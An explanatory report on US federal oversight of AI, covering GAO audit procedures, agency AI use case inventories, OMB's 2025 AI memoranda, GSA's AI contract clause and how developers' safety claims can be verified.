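# Federal oversight of AI risk and transparency in the United States

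## Who oversees AI in the federal government, and how audits work

Federal oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States covers both the AI that government agencies use in their own work, such as software that helps a veterans' hospital process medical scans, and the AI that private companies develop and sell, such as the general-purpose models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In this field, "developers" are the companies that train such models, and "frontier models" are the most capable models of the day. The country has no single AI regulator and no general AI law.

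On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The executive branch now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, and the initials appear in official names, but nearly everyone else still writes AI.

Most federal AI rules concern the government's own AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, lists 94 government-wide AI requirements, all of which fall on federal bodies. But GAO looked only for requirements of that kind, so the count cannot show that duties on companies are rare. Enacted laws are better evidence. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's list from August 2026, has one entry under enacted legislation, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate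 images, including AI-made ones, published without the subject's consent. Steptoe warns that its list is selective, and it omits the AI provisions in the 2026 defense authorization act. According to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, those provisions concern how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, so they too are rules for the government.

### The overseers

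The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells agencies how to use and buy AI, mainly through memoranda. It also reviews each agency's AI use case inventory, the public list of AI systems that federal law requires the agency to produce each year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing. At the time of that briefing, NIST also housed the department's AI testing center, now named CAISSI, which works with developers through voluntary agreements.

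Industry regulators, such as those for banks, medicines and securities markets, deal with AI when a business they supervise uses or sells it. No industry regulator is responsible for frontier models as such.

Most large departments have an inspector general, whose office audits and investigates the department and reports to the department's head and Congress. The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets these offices subpoena documents from outside the government, but only for work on their own department's programs and spending. GAO works across the whole government. According to its protocols for dealing with agencies (GAO, 2019), it meets periodically with inspectors general to avoid duplicating audits. GAO's criminal investigators also refer possible violations of law to inspectors general.

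Congressional committees oversee the agencies and can also question companies. They can request information by letter, but a letter has no legal force. At hearings, officials and executives testify on the public record. In January 2026, for example, a House Science subcommittee called Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), as the only witness on the administration's AI plan, partly to prepare new legislation. Committees can also subpoena testimony or documents, and a witness who defies a subpoena risks a contempt charge. Congress also controls each agency's funding and can write reporting duties into law. One such duty, which GAO lists among the 94, requires OMB to brief committees every year until December 2027 on how it ensures that AI contracts protect privacy and government data.

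### How a GAO audit runs

GAO's reviews of government AI are mostly performance audits. A performance audit compares an agency's practices against a stated standard and recommends changes, which the agency may decline.

GAO (2025) estimates that about 95 percent of its work starts in Congress. Roughly half of that work comes from laws that order a study and half from requests by committee leaders, with more than 600 new orders and requests in a typical year. Congress usually picks the subject, but it does not choose the method or the findings. The head of GAO, the Comptroller General, can also start an audit without a request, as happened with the 2025 review of AI requirements.

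GAO notifies the agency in writing and expects an opening meeting within 14 days of asking for one. Designing the audit takes about three months, according to GAO's *The Report Process*. Much of the design work is choosing the standard to audit against, which auditors call the criteria. The criteria can come from a law, an OMB memorandum, or the agency's own goals for its program. Auditors may also develop their own criteria under the professional standards in GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*.

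Then the auditors collect evidence. GAO's protocols sort it into four kinds:

- physical evidence, which auditors get by inspecting or observing something directly
- documents, including contracts, accounts and electronic databases
- testimony, from interviews and questionnaires
- analysis, meaning calculations and comparisons that GAO makes or commissions

Auditors must have sufficient and appropriate evidence to support their conclusions. When evidence is missing, auditing standards require them to consider whether the gap could itself be a finding, so keeping poor records does little to protect an agency.

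Audit findings have a fixed structure. Graduate School USA's training text *Audit Findings* defines the criteria as what is "required, desired, or achievable", the condition as the situation that exists, and the effect as the condition's actual or potential consequences. Auditors also look for the cause, because a recommendation that doesn't address it is unlikely to fix much.

One small AI case shows how the parts fit together. In December 2023, GAO examined the AI inventory of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The criteria were OMB's instructions, which specify what data each entry must contain. The condition was that some of those data were missing and others were wrong. The effect was a risk to VA's management of its AI. In *Veterans Affairs*, a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee, Harris (2025) warned that the department could be relying on faulty data to manage it.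 GAO recommended that VA complete the inventory and check it against the instructions.

Before publishing a report, GAO sends the agency a draft and generally allows 7 to 30 days for comment. It expects one position from the whole agency, with reasons for any disagreement. If the agency disputes a finding, GAO prints the objection and its own reply, and usually reproduces the agency's letter in an appendix. Agencies can also decline to respond. For the 2025 review, officials at OMB and OSTP declined to meet the auditors, although OSTP sent written feedback. GAO then sent its draft to five bodies. Three offered technical comments, one had no comments, and OMB did not respond. GAO published all of this in the report, and it can do little more when an office will not talk to it.

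GAO normally issues the final report about two weeks after the comments. The members of Congress who requested it may delay its release for up to 30 days, but reports required by law become public as soon as GAO issues them. Classified reports go only to readers with clearance and a need to know, and GAO generally posts just their unclassified titles.

If the report contains recommendations, the agency has 180 days to send GAO and several congressional committees a written statement of what it has done or plans to do. The agency also sends the statement to the committees that set its budget, along with its next request for money, so they can raise an ignored recommendation when they consider funding. GAO keeps open recommendations in a public database and checks for itself whether the agency has acted. It closes a recommendation when the agency has carried it out in substance, or when circumstances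 have changed and the recommendation no longer matters. The VA recommendation was still open in September 2025, about 21 months after GAO made it.

### What GAO cannot do

GAO cannot order an agency to act on its findings. If an agency cannot or will not act, GAO can make a suggestion to Congress, called a "matter for congressional consideration," which Congress may also ignore.

GAO can compel access to agency records. *Title 31*, as reproduced by govinfo, sets out the procedure. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, who has 20 days to hand over the record or explain the refusal. If the agency still withholds the record, the Comptroller General sends a formal report to the President, the director of OMB, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress. After another 20 days the Comptroller General may sue, and a court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

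GAO cannot sue for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, which may well include some of the most consequential government uses of AI. It also cannot sue if the President or the director of OMB personally certifies that a record is covered by the freedom-of-information exemption for internal deliberations or the one for law enforcement, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations. According to GAO, Congress meant this to be a very high bar, but the certification can still come from the director of OMB, the office that writes the rules for government AI.

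GAO has much less power over private companies. It may subpoena a company's record only if a law, or an agreement with that company, already gives it access to the record. GAO has access in certain circumstances to contractors that receive federal money, but it has no general right to enter a developer's offices and inspect its training data, internal test results or security. If a company sells nothing to the government, GAO mostly depends on what the company chooses to share.

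If a developer gives its test results to a federal agency, GAO can in principle read the agency's copy, because GAO's access to agency files covers business-confidential and proprietary data. GAO must keep the material as confidential as the agency would have to, so it might learn that a company's public statement was wrong and still be unable to publish the document that proves it.

### The 2021 accountability framework

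Audits need criteria, and few existed for AI in 2021, so GAO had to assemble some. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws on a forum of experts from government, industry and nonprofits, a literature review and interviews, and organizes the resulting criteria under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, an article in the government auditors' magazine INTOSAI Journal, describes the framework as a way to verify AI systems independently and to let organizations know in advance how auditors will judge them.

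The framework contains 31 practices, according to the counts in Harris's testimony. Nine concern governance, such as setting clear goals for a system and hiring people with the skills to run it. Eight concern data, including recording where the training data came from and assessing possible bias. Nine concern performance, which managers should measure for each component and for the system as a whole. The last five concern monitoring to keep a system reliable and relevant after launch. Each practice comes with questions for managers and procedures for auditors and outside assessors.

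GAO wrote the framework for "federal agencies and other entities", so a private evaluator could use it to assess a developer, but nothing requires the developer to grant access. Within government, the framework probably suits systems that agencies build better than those they rent. An agency that built its own fraud detector can document where the training data came from, but one that rents a frontier model generally cannot, because the developer holds that information. GAO itself cautioned that the inputs and operations of AI systems are "not always visible".

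### The reporting duty of 2023 and its repeal

In October 2023 President Biden issued executive order 14110. Most of its more than 100 requirements applied to federal agencies, but one section required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government, including the results of their safety tests. It covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10^26 operations. The legal basis for this section was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 through executive order 14148.

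No federal statute appears to have replaced that duty. Steptoe's August 2026 list includes no such law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a June bill, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, under which developers would publish a report on risks and precautions with each new frontier model. As of September, none of the eleven bills covered in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious frontier AI bills as of December 4, all still proposals.

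States have moved faster than the federal government. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that the more modest state bills, which mirror what the industry already does, have become law, while the most demanding have stalled.

The executive branch has made demands without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, led to a testing framework that the government has not published. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. Developers may therefore be handing over more than any statute requires. However, a later president can drop such demands, as happened with Executive Order 14110.

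### What it means to verify a safety claim

A safety claim is a developer's statement about what its model can do, how well its safeguards work or what procedures the company follows. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusals, filters and account suspensions. Verifying a claim means checking it against evidence that the developer did not select.

Nobody can test the claim "our model refuses to help build weapons" until someone specifies which version of the model and which weapons it covers, and whether a vague answer with one useful detail counts as a refusal. Auditors need criteria for the same reason.

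Suppose the developer then publishes a test in which the model refused all 500 requests on a list. The result is evidence, and it may be honest, but the developer wrote the list. An outsider who reruns the same requests confirms little beyond the reported count. Verification starts when a third-party evaluator, meaning an organization outside both the developer and the government, writes its own requests. It might rephrase them, translate them, or split one dangerous question into ten that look harmless. It also has to test the version that customers use, because a developer that supplies a special copy for testing is again choosing the evidence.

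One detailed, usable answer on building a weapon disproves the claim, but refusals can never fully prove it. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that it refuses 1,000 randomly drawn requests in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000, which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 0.3 percent. A perfect score on 1,000 requests is therefore compatible with nearly three harmful answers in every thousand. The calculation also understates the risk, because people who want a weapon don't draw their requests at random but keep whatever wording worked.

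According to GAO, government auditors assess a control at up to three levels: whether its design could achieve the aim, whether the organization has put it into operation, and whether it has worked consistently over the period in question. For an AI model's weapons filter, an evaluator would first assess whether the design could catch a request that a user spreads over several conversations. To check that the filter is in operation, the evaluator would need to know whether the developer runs it on every product, including the versions it sells to other businesses. Checking consistency over time requires logs. Anyone with an account can test the filter by typing requests into the model, but this covers only part of the assessment. The developer holds the design documents, settings and logs, so how far verification can go depends on who has a right to see them.

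### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each agency, law and investigation in the chapters that follow.

1. Who may look? It could be a government auditor, a regulator, an evaluator that the developer hired, or any member of the public. An evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill for its next contract is in a different position from one that does not.

2. Can anyone compel access? GAO can take an agency to court over a record. CAISSI's voluntary agreements rest on the developer's consent, and a developer may withhold consent at the moment when a check would matter most.

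3. What do they examine? Reading a company's policy is easier than testing its model, and tests are easier to arrange than access to internal logs. Order 14110 compelled developers to report, but the tests in those reports were largely their own, so the government got disclosure without verification.

4. Do the results become public? If they stay confidential, officials may be able to act on them, but customers, investors and other researchers have to take the officials' word.

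5. What follows if the claim is false? For an agency the usual answer is an open recommendation and perhaps an awkward hearing. For a developer it may be nothing at all, or it may be a lawsuit under consumer protection or securities law, which can reach a false statement about AI even though neither body of law was written with AI in mind.

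## The 94 federal requirements and the incomplete lists of government AI

To count the government's AI duties, GAO's auditors read five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda. They kept each requirement that was still current in July 2025 and that either applied across the government or had government-wide effects. GAO arrived at 94, and its appendix gives the source of each one. Sorted by source, they look like this:

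| Who must act | From statutes | From executive orders | From OMB memoranda | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Office of the President | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OMB | 9 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| White House science office (OSTP) and its committees | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Commerce Department and its AI advisory committee | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| General Services Administration | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| National Science Foundation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
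| Federal agencies in general | 1 | 19 | 31 | 51 |
| Total | 35 | 21 | 38 | 94 |

Of the 94 requirements, 59 rest on documents that a president or an OMB director can replace without Congress, and such documents are often replaced. The two memoranda behind 38 of the requirements date from April 2025 and replaced two from 2024.

More than half of the statutory requirements come from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which is mostly about research, standards and advisory committees. Two other laws matter more for oversight. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on how agencies buy and use AI, and requires each agency to publish either a plan for following the guidance or a statement that it does not use AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 is the legal basis for the AI use case inventories.

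The 51 duties that apply to agencies in general fall into four groups. Twelve concern research, data and training. Seventeen concern buying AI. Eleven apply only to "high-impact" uses, roughly those where an AI output is the main basis for a decision that seriously affects someone. The other eleven cover general management, such as appointing a chief AI officer and publishing a strategy.

The total of 94 isn't very meaningful. An instruction to "be cognizant" of vendors' unsolicited use of AI and the duty to shut down a high-impact system that breaks the rules each count as one requirement. The inventory duty appears three times, because a law, an executive order and a memorandum each impose it. One requirement is for a committee to advise a council that, according to OSTP, no longer exists.

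None of the 94 requirements applies directly to private developers, but some affect companies through their government contracts. Agencies may buy only large language models that meet two principles, on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and a vendor that violates them may have to pay for its model's removal. Agencies must also test high-impact AI before using it, but an agency that can't see the underlying model may send the vendor test data and accept the results of the vendor's own testing.

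GAO also describes ten executive-branch groups with an oversight or advisory role. They are OSTP, the National Science and Technology Council, four interagency committees and working groups, the National AI Initiative Office, a center of expertise at the General Services Administration, and two panels that advise the president. Nearly all of their listed responsibilities involve advising or coordinating. GAO does not mention that any of them can inspect a developer or stop a system.

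OMB and OSTP declined to meet the auditors for this review, though both had given interviews for GAO's report on generative AI, published less than two months earlier. Their refusal probably did little harm to the count, since the laws and orders are public. It would have mattered more if GAO had been checking whether anyone carries out the 94 requirements, but the review only describes them and makes no recommendations. The inventory requirement is the main one that outsiders can check for themselves, because agencies must publish their inventories.

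### What an entry must contain

The Advancing American AI Act directs OMB to require every agency to list its current and planned AI uses, share the list with other agencies and, as far as practicable, publish it. This statutory duty runs only through 2027. After that, the lists will depend on the executive branch's willingness to continue them under OMB's guidance, which has no end date.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out 32 possible fields for each entry. Twenty-three are general and cover the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its stage of development, the vendor's name, the data used to train or evaluate it, and whether it involves personal information. The other nine deal with risk. Agencies must fill them in only for fully deployed uses that they themselves have classed as high-impact, so a pilot is exempt even if it affects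 real people.

Agencies must list systems they are still developing or buying, pilots, systems in operation, and those retired since the last inventory. In doubt, they should include a use. But several kinds of AI stay off the lists or appear only in outline:

- The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not file inventories at all.
- Other agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system.
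- Basic and applied research is exempt, unless it aims at a tool for the agency's own use or the AI already influences decisions about individuals.
- Twenty common uses, including drafting documents, writing code and managing cybersecurity controls, can go on a shared checklist without individual entries, provided they are not high-impact.

An agency may also withhold all or part of an entry from the public version if the law allows it to keep the information secret. OMB does not allow agencies to withhold information to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking, or to avoid embarrassment.

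### What GAO found in 2023

GAO's December 2023 audit, which faulted the Department of Veterans Affairs' inventory, reviewed the fiscal year 2022 AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three reported none. Agencies said they were using the AI in only about 200 of those cases.

Five of the 20 inventories were complete. The other 15 had missing or wrong data. For example, some omitted a system's stage of development or whether the agency could release the entry. Two inventories contained systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

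GAO's test was fairly lenient because it compared agencies' reports only with the reporting instructions. An inventory could pass with every field filled in and still omit a system that nobody had told its compilers about.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen were for an agency to complete and correct its inventory. By July 2025, agencies had carried out four of the 35, and none of those four concerned inventories. GAO's tracking page lists the same four as closed and the other 31 as open.

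Most of the page's notes date from 2024, and they describe different situations. The Department of Homeland Security submitted a newer inventory, but GAO found gaps in it. The Department of Transportation had followed an earlier year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it had updated its list but didn't provide a copy for review. Agencies have since published new inventories under new instructions, so an open recommendation doesn't prove that a list is still as poor as it was in 2023.

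A closed recommendation can also be misleading. GAO had recommended that OMB publish a roadmap for its AI policy, and in July 2024 GAO accepted President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as fulfilling the recommendation. President Trump rescinded the order six months later, but GAO's page still marks the recommendation as implemented.

### The Small Business Administration

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which provides loans and advice to small firms, published no AI inventory until March 12, 2026, more than five years after the executive order that required one. It was not among the 15 agencies with faulty inventories. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, a May 2026 audit, describes how the delay happened.

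In 2021, SBA adopted a machine-learning tool to look for fraud in pandemic loans. The tool estimated the fraud risk in applications for loan forgiveness and automatically cleared those it rated low-risk. But from 2021 to 2023, SBA officials believed the agency had no AI to report, because they had asked about AI only inside the office of the chief information officer. GAO already knew of the tool from its own March 2025 report on fraud in the loan programs, but the inventories gave no indication that it existed.

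In 2024, SBA compiled an internal list of 21 uses and announced on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but it never did. Officials could not tell GAO why, or whether the list had gone to OMB. Nobody had documented the decisions, and the staff responsible had left.

SBA then paused all its AI uses in March 2025. It finally published an inventory with seven entries, all early projects that officials say do not yet involve end users. The accompanying checklist of common uses adds only estimated license counts, according to SBA's *AI inventory* page.

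GAO recommended that SBA write reporting procedures that specify responsibilities, and SBA agreed. A bill in Congress, the *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026*, would legally require such procedures.

Four months after GAO's report, SBA's inspector general found another gap. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the inventory omitted a pilot the agency was running to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Bracken connects the pilot with a $300,000 contract that SBA signed with the software company Palantir in January 2026. If that is the right contract, the omission may have broken no rule, because the pilot began after the December 2025 deadline for reporting to OMB, and OMB only encourages agencies to update their public lists between deadlines.

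The more serious dispute was over risk. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, while SBA managers said it did not qualify, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one for a better way to identify high-impact uses, but the agency still decides the classification.

### The latest totals

OMB published the combined inventory for 2025 on April 14, 2026. It lists 3,611 AI uses, and agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

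Published growth rates differ because the total for 2024 changed. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 percent from 1,757 uses, which was close to the first published figure for 2024. Several agencies had missed the deadline, and the list later grew to 2,133, as FedScoop reported. The increase from this fuller count is 69 percent, which is the better number.

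Even 69 percent overstates the spread of AI. The space agency NASA went from 18 listed uses to 425 after it started including research projects that it had previously left out. That change accounts for more than a quarter of the government-wide increase, though NASA's spokeswoman told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency's actual use had not changed much. But the lists also leave out some AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that they omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting program launched in 2025. Nobody outside the government can say how much AI that is.

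Agencies also change the lists after publication. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first appeared on February 10, about two weeks after the deadline, and the files now on the page date from April and May. Several agencies revised their inventories around the April deadline for high-impact uses to comply with OMB's rules. FedScoop found that some added detail and some removed the high-impact label from a use.

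### Reading one entry

The FBI uses machine learning at its field offices to sort threat reports by urgency. In the 2024 inventory, this use had the label then used for systems that could affect people's rights or safety. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries between the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies downgraded 32 of them in 2025, including this one. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

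A reader can still learn a fair amount from the general fields in OMB's template, which cover the tool's purpose and outputs, the date it went into operation, any vendor, the data behind the model, and whether the tool uses demographic variables such as age or sex. But the Justice Department, the FBI's parent, may leave out details that the law lets it withhold, including on law enforcement grounds.

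After the downgrade, the Justice Department no longer has to answer the nine questions about risk, including whether the tool was tested before use, whether it was independently reviewed, and whether people can contest the outcome. The department may have done all of these things, but the public would no longer learn that from the inventory.

Restoring the label would have limited benefit because seven of the nine risk questions, including those on testing and independent review, are multiple choice. For a triage tool, the most important figure is how often it gives a real threat low priority, but OMB's template has no field for error rates, who ran the tests, or what the independent reviewer concluded. For a high-impact use, the agency must record the reviewer's results in an internal impact assessment, but the inventory discloses only whether that assessment is complete. GAO could request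 the document, but the public sees only the multiple-choice answer the agency selected.

Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required risk information. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had described its protections for veterans in more detail in 2024 than in 2025. Friedler acknowledged that the department might be taking the same care as before but publishing less about it.

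Following one system from year to year is also hard. The FBI's 2023 inventory included Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service that can recognize faces, but the Justice Department's 2024 inventory did not, according to FedScoop. The FBI may have stopped using it, renamed the entry or withheld it. OMB now requires agencies to keep a retired use on the list for one more year, which should make some disappearances easier to explain. ID numbers would show whether two entries describe the same system, but Brookings found that some agencies' entries have none, and OMB lets agencies delete the column of ID numbers from the version they publish.

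## Federal purchasing and privacy guidance

An agency that buys an AI system can learn far more about it than the system's inventory entry shows, because the agency can require information as a condition of the sale. To win a federal contract, a developer may have to agree to provide test results that no federal law appears to require, and the agency can then enforce that agreement. Agencies have this leverage only over companies that want federal contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies order from, proposed new AI terms in 2026. In response, the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' group, warned that needlessly burdensome requirements can drive companies out of the federal market.

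OMB set the main rules on April 3, 2025, in two memoranda signed by its director, Russell Vought. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it.

### High-impact AI

M-25-21 reserves its strictest rules for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

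- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and similar programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

A use can qualify even if a human makes the final decision. The memo also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for an agency's action. The list includes diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't qualify must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision at any time. The list leaves out some uses that the Biden administration's version included, according to Brookings'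 *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

Whether an AI use falls into the stricter category depends largely on how agencies interpret "a principal basis." FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI uses supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably fall outside that category. Applicant screening is on the list of uses presumed to belong in it, so the exemption probably depends on treating the AI's output as one input among several.

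For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before launch, in a way that reflects real-world outcomes.
2. Complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights.
3. Monitor the system after launch for declining performance and harm.
4. Train the people who operate it.
5. Keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
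6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they follow these practices, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. The impact assessment needs comments from an independent reviewer, meaning an employee of the same agency who did not help develop the system, so no outside review is required.

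The chief AI officer can exempt a small, short pilot from the practices and can waive any of them for a particular system. A waiver requires a written finding that compliance would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must recertify it every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, or state that it has none. Brookings notes that the memo kept the earlier waiver process but now explicitly requires this disclosure. The process is weakened because the officer who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI adoption within the agency.

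### What contracts must require

M-25-22 applies to contracts awarded under solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. It doesn't cover intelligence agencies, national security systems or AI that a contractor chooses to use in its own work. It also exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text.

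The purchasing guidance's most useful terms for checking a vendor's claims concern testing. The contract must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter, and the vendor must provide the access and time needed. The agency must use test data that it has defined itself, which should resemble real data and stay hidden from the vendor. Because the agency chooses the test data, it can verify the vendor's claims without relying on the vendor's own evidence.

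The agency may instead let the vendor run the tests. It must then supervise closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce them, "if practicable." An agency short of data scientists will probably find this option attractive.

The contract must also permanently bar the vendor from training commercial models on the agency's nonpublic data, or on the system's outputs, without explicit consent. It must describe how the vendor tests the system, and it can't stop the agency from sharing the test methods or results internally. For high-impact uses, the agency should get enough information from the vendor to complete the impact assessment. For other uses, the memo only encourages agencies to obtain documentation. Neither memo requires an agency to publish test results.

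In December 2025, OMB added a documentation rule for large language models. Memorandum M-26-04 tells agencies to obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer built and tested the product. Agencies still have to check the card because the developer writes it.

### GSA's contract clause

GSA published two drafts of its AI procurement clause. The first, from March 2026, would have required contractors to disclose any AI system they used in performing a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the second draft.

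The final version took effect on October 19, 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes several provisions that bear on safety claims:

- The government may run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses.
- It may suspend use of the model at any time.
- The contractor must report a material change within seven days if the change weakens the model's safeguards, makes its outputs more biased or degrades its performance.

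The right to run assessments lets the government test a model's behavior, but does not by itself give it access to the developer's logs or internal test results. The notice rule also depends on the contractor to detect a change and judge it material. Even so, the rule addresses a problem with rented models, which a developer can update after the agency has finished testing.

Industry won some important concessions. The clause generally no longer covers AI that contractors use internally. It applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had asked for. A developer that supplies a model but never handles government data may therefore have no obligations to the government under the clause, although it probably knows more about the model's weaknesses than the prime contractor does. The prime contractor remains responsible and must use "best efforts"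 to vet its AI subcontractors.

GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its own acquisition regulation, so it can withdraw it without a formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

### GAO's audit of AI purchases

Contract rights help little if buyers don't know how to use them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an April audit requested by two senators, examined 13 purchases in detail: four each at the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials at these agencies and the Commerce Department. The sample doesn't represent the whole government. The contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025,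 before OMB's memoranda, so they show the problems OMB was trying to fix but not whether it succeeded.

According to the audit, an agency that writes its own requirements can include suitable AI terms, but the process is slow. Taking what a vendor offers is faster, but the agency may get AI it never specified. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for.

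Using an existing government-wide contract also saves time but gives an agency less control. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used one to buy generative AI that helps write disaster plans, because it would have missed key deadlines with a new contract. Officials then found that they couldn't require the vendor to test the system after the award.

The Defense Department can also use "other transaction agreements," which generally fall outside federal purchasing regulations. In July 2025 it signed four such agreements with leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The agreements offer flexibility to companies that don't usually sell to the government, but they don't always include the standard oversight clauses, so officials must decide which protections to add. GAO had found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency.

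Officials at all five agencies reported problems in the same six areas:

- **Expertise.** VA staff buying AI to help process benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too few technical experts.
- **Data rights.** FEMA couldn't share a damage-assessment model's outputs with state and federal partners, because it hadn't obtained the rights when it signed the contract.
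- **Speed.** VA leaders said that an ordinary contract can take two years to award.
- **Requirements.** The military's Maven program, which uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, started without well-defined requirements. Officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables.
- **Testing.** Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal AI tests don't yet exist. The institute's testing center, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the time of the audit and renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026, planned to help other agencies evaluate commercial systems.
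- **Cost.** The Army received proposals for targeting software at about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. It turned the offer down.

Some programs had found solutions. Maven gave several vendors small contracts to test their products before awarding larger ones. GSA tested competing models for reliability before signing multiyear contracts for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal agencies.

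None of the four agencies whose AI purchases GAO examined was systematically recording what it had learned, because their policies didn't require it. VA dropped a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts after concluding that the benefit over existing tools didn't justify the cost. It didn't record any lessons, even though it had several other AI purchases related to suicide prevention. FEMA officials noticed that a damage-assessment model had trouble telling types of dwellings apart. They told the vendor but didn't document the problem, and FEMA extended its use of that vendor for another year.

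OMB wants agencies to share what they learn from buying AI, including contract language and negotiated prices, through an online repository run by GSA. GAO recommended that four agencies require their staff to collect and submit these lessons. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. If they follow through, agency buyers will benefit, but the public won't see the repository because M-25-22 limits access to executive branch agencies.

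### GAO's audit of the privacy guidance

In March 2026, GAO published an audit of whether OMB's guidance helps agencies protect personal data when they use AI. GAO began the audit on its own authority. In January 2025, it held a three-day online panel of 12 experts, three each from federal agencies, universities, nongovernmental organizations and industry. They identified ten privacy risks, including AI's ability to re-identify people in anonymized data and to infer private facts by combining separate records. OMB's memo M-25-21 requires agencies to consider privacy but doesn't specify such risks.

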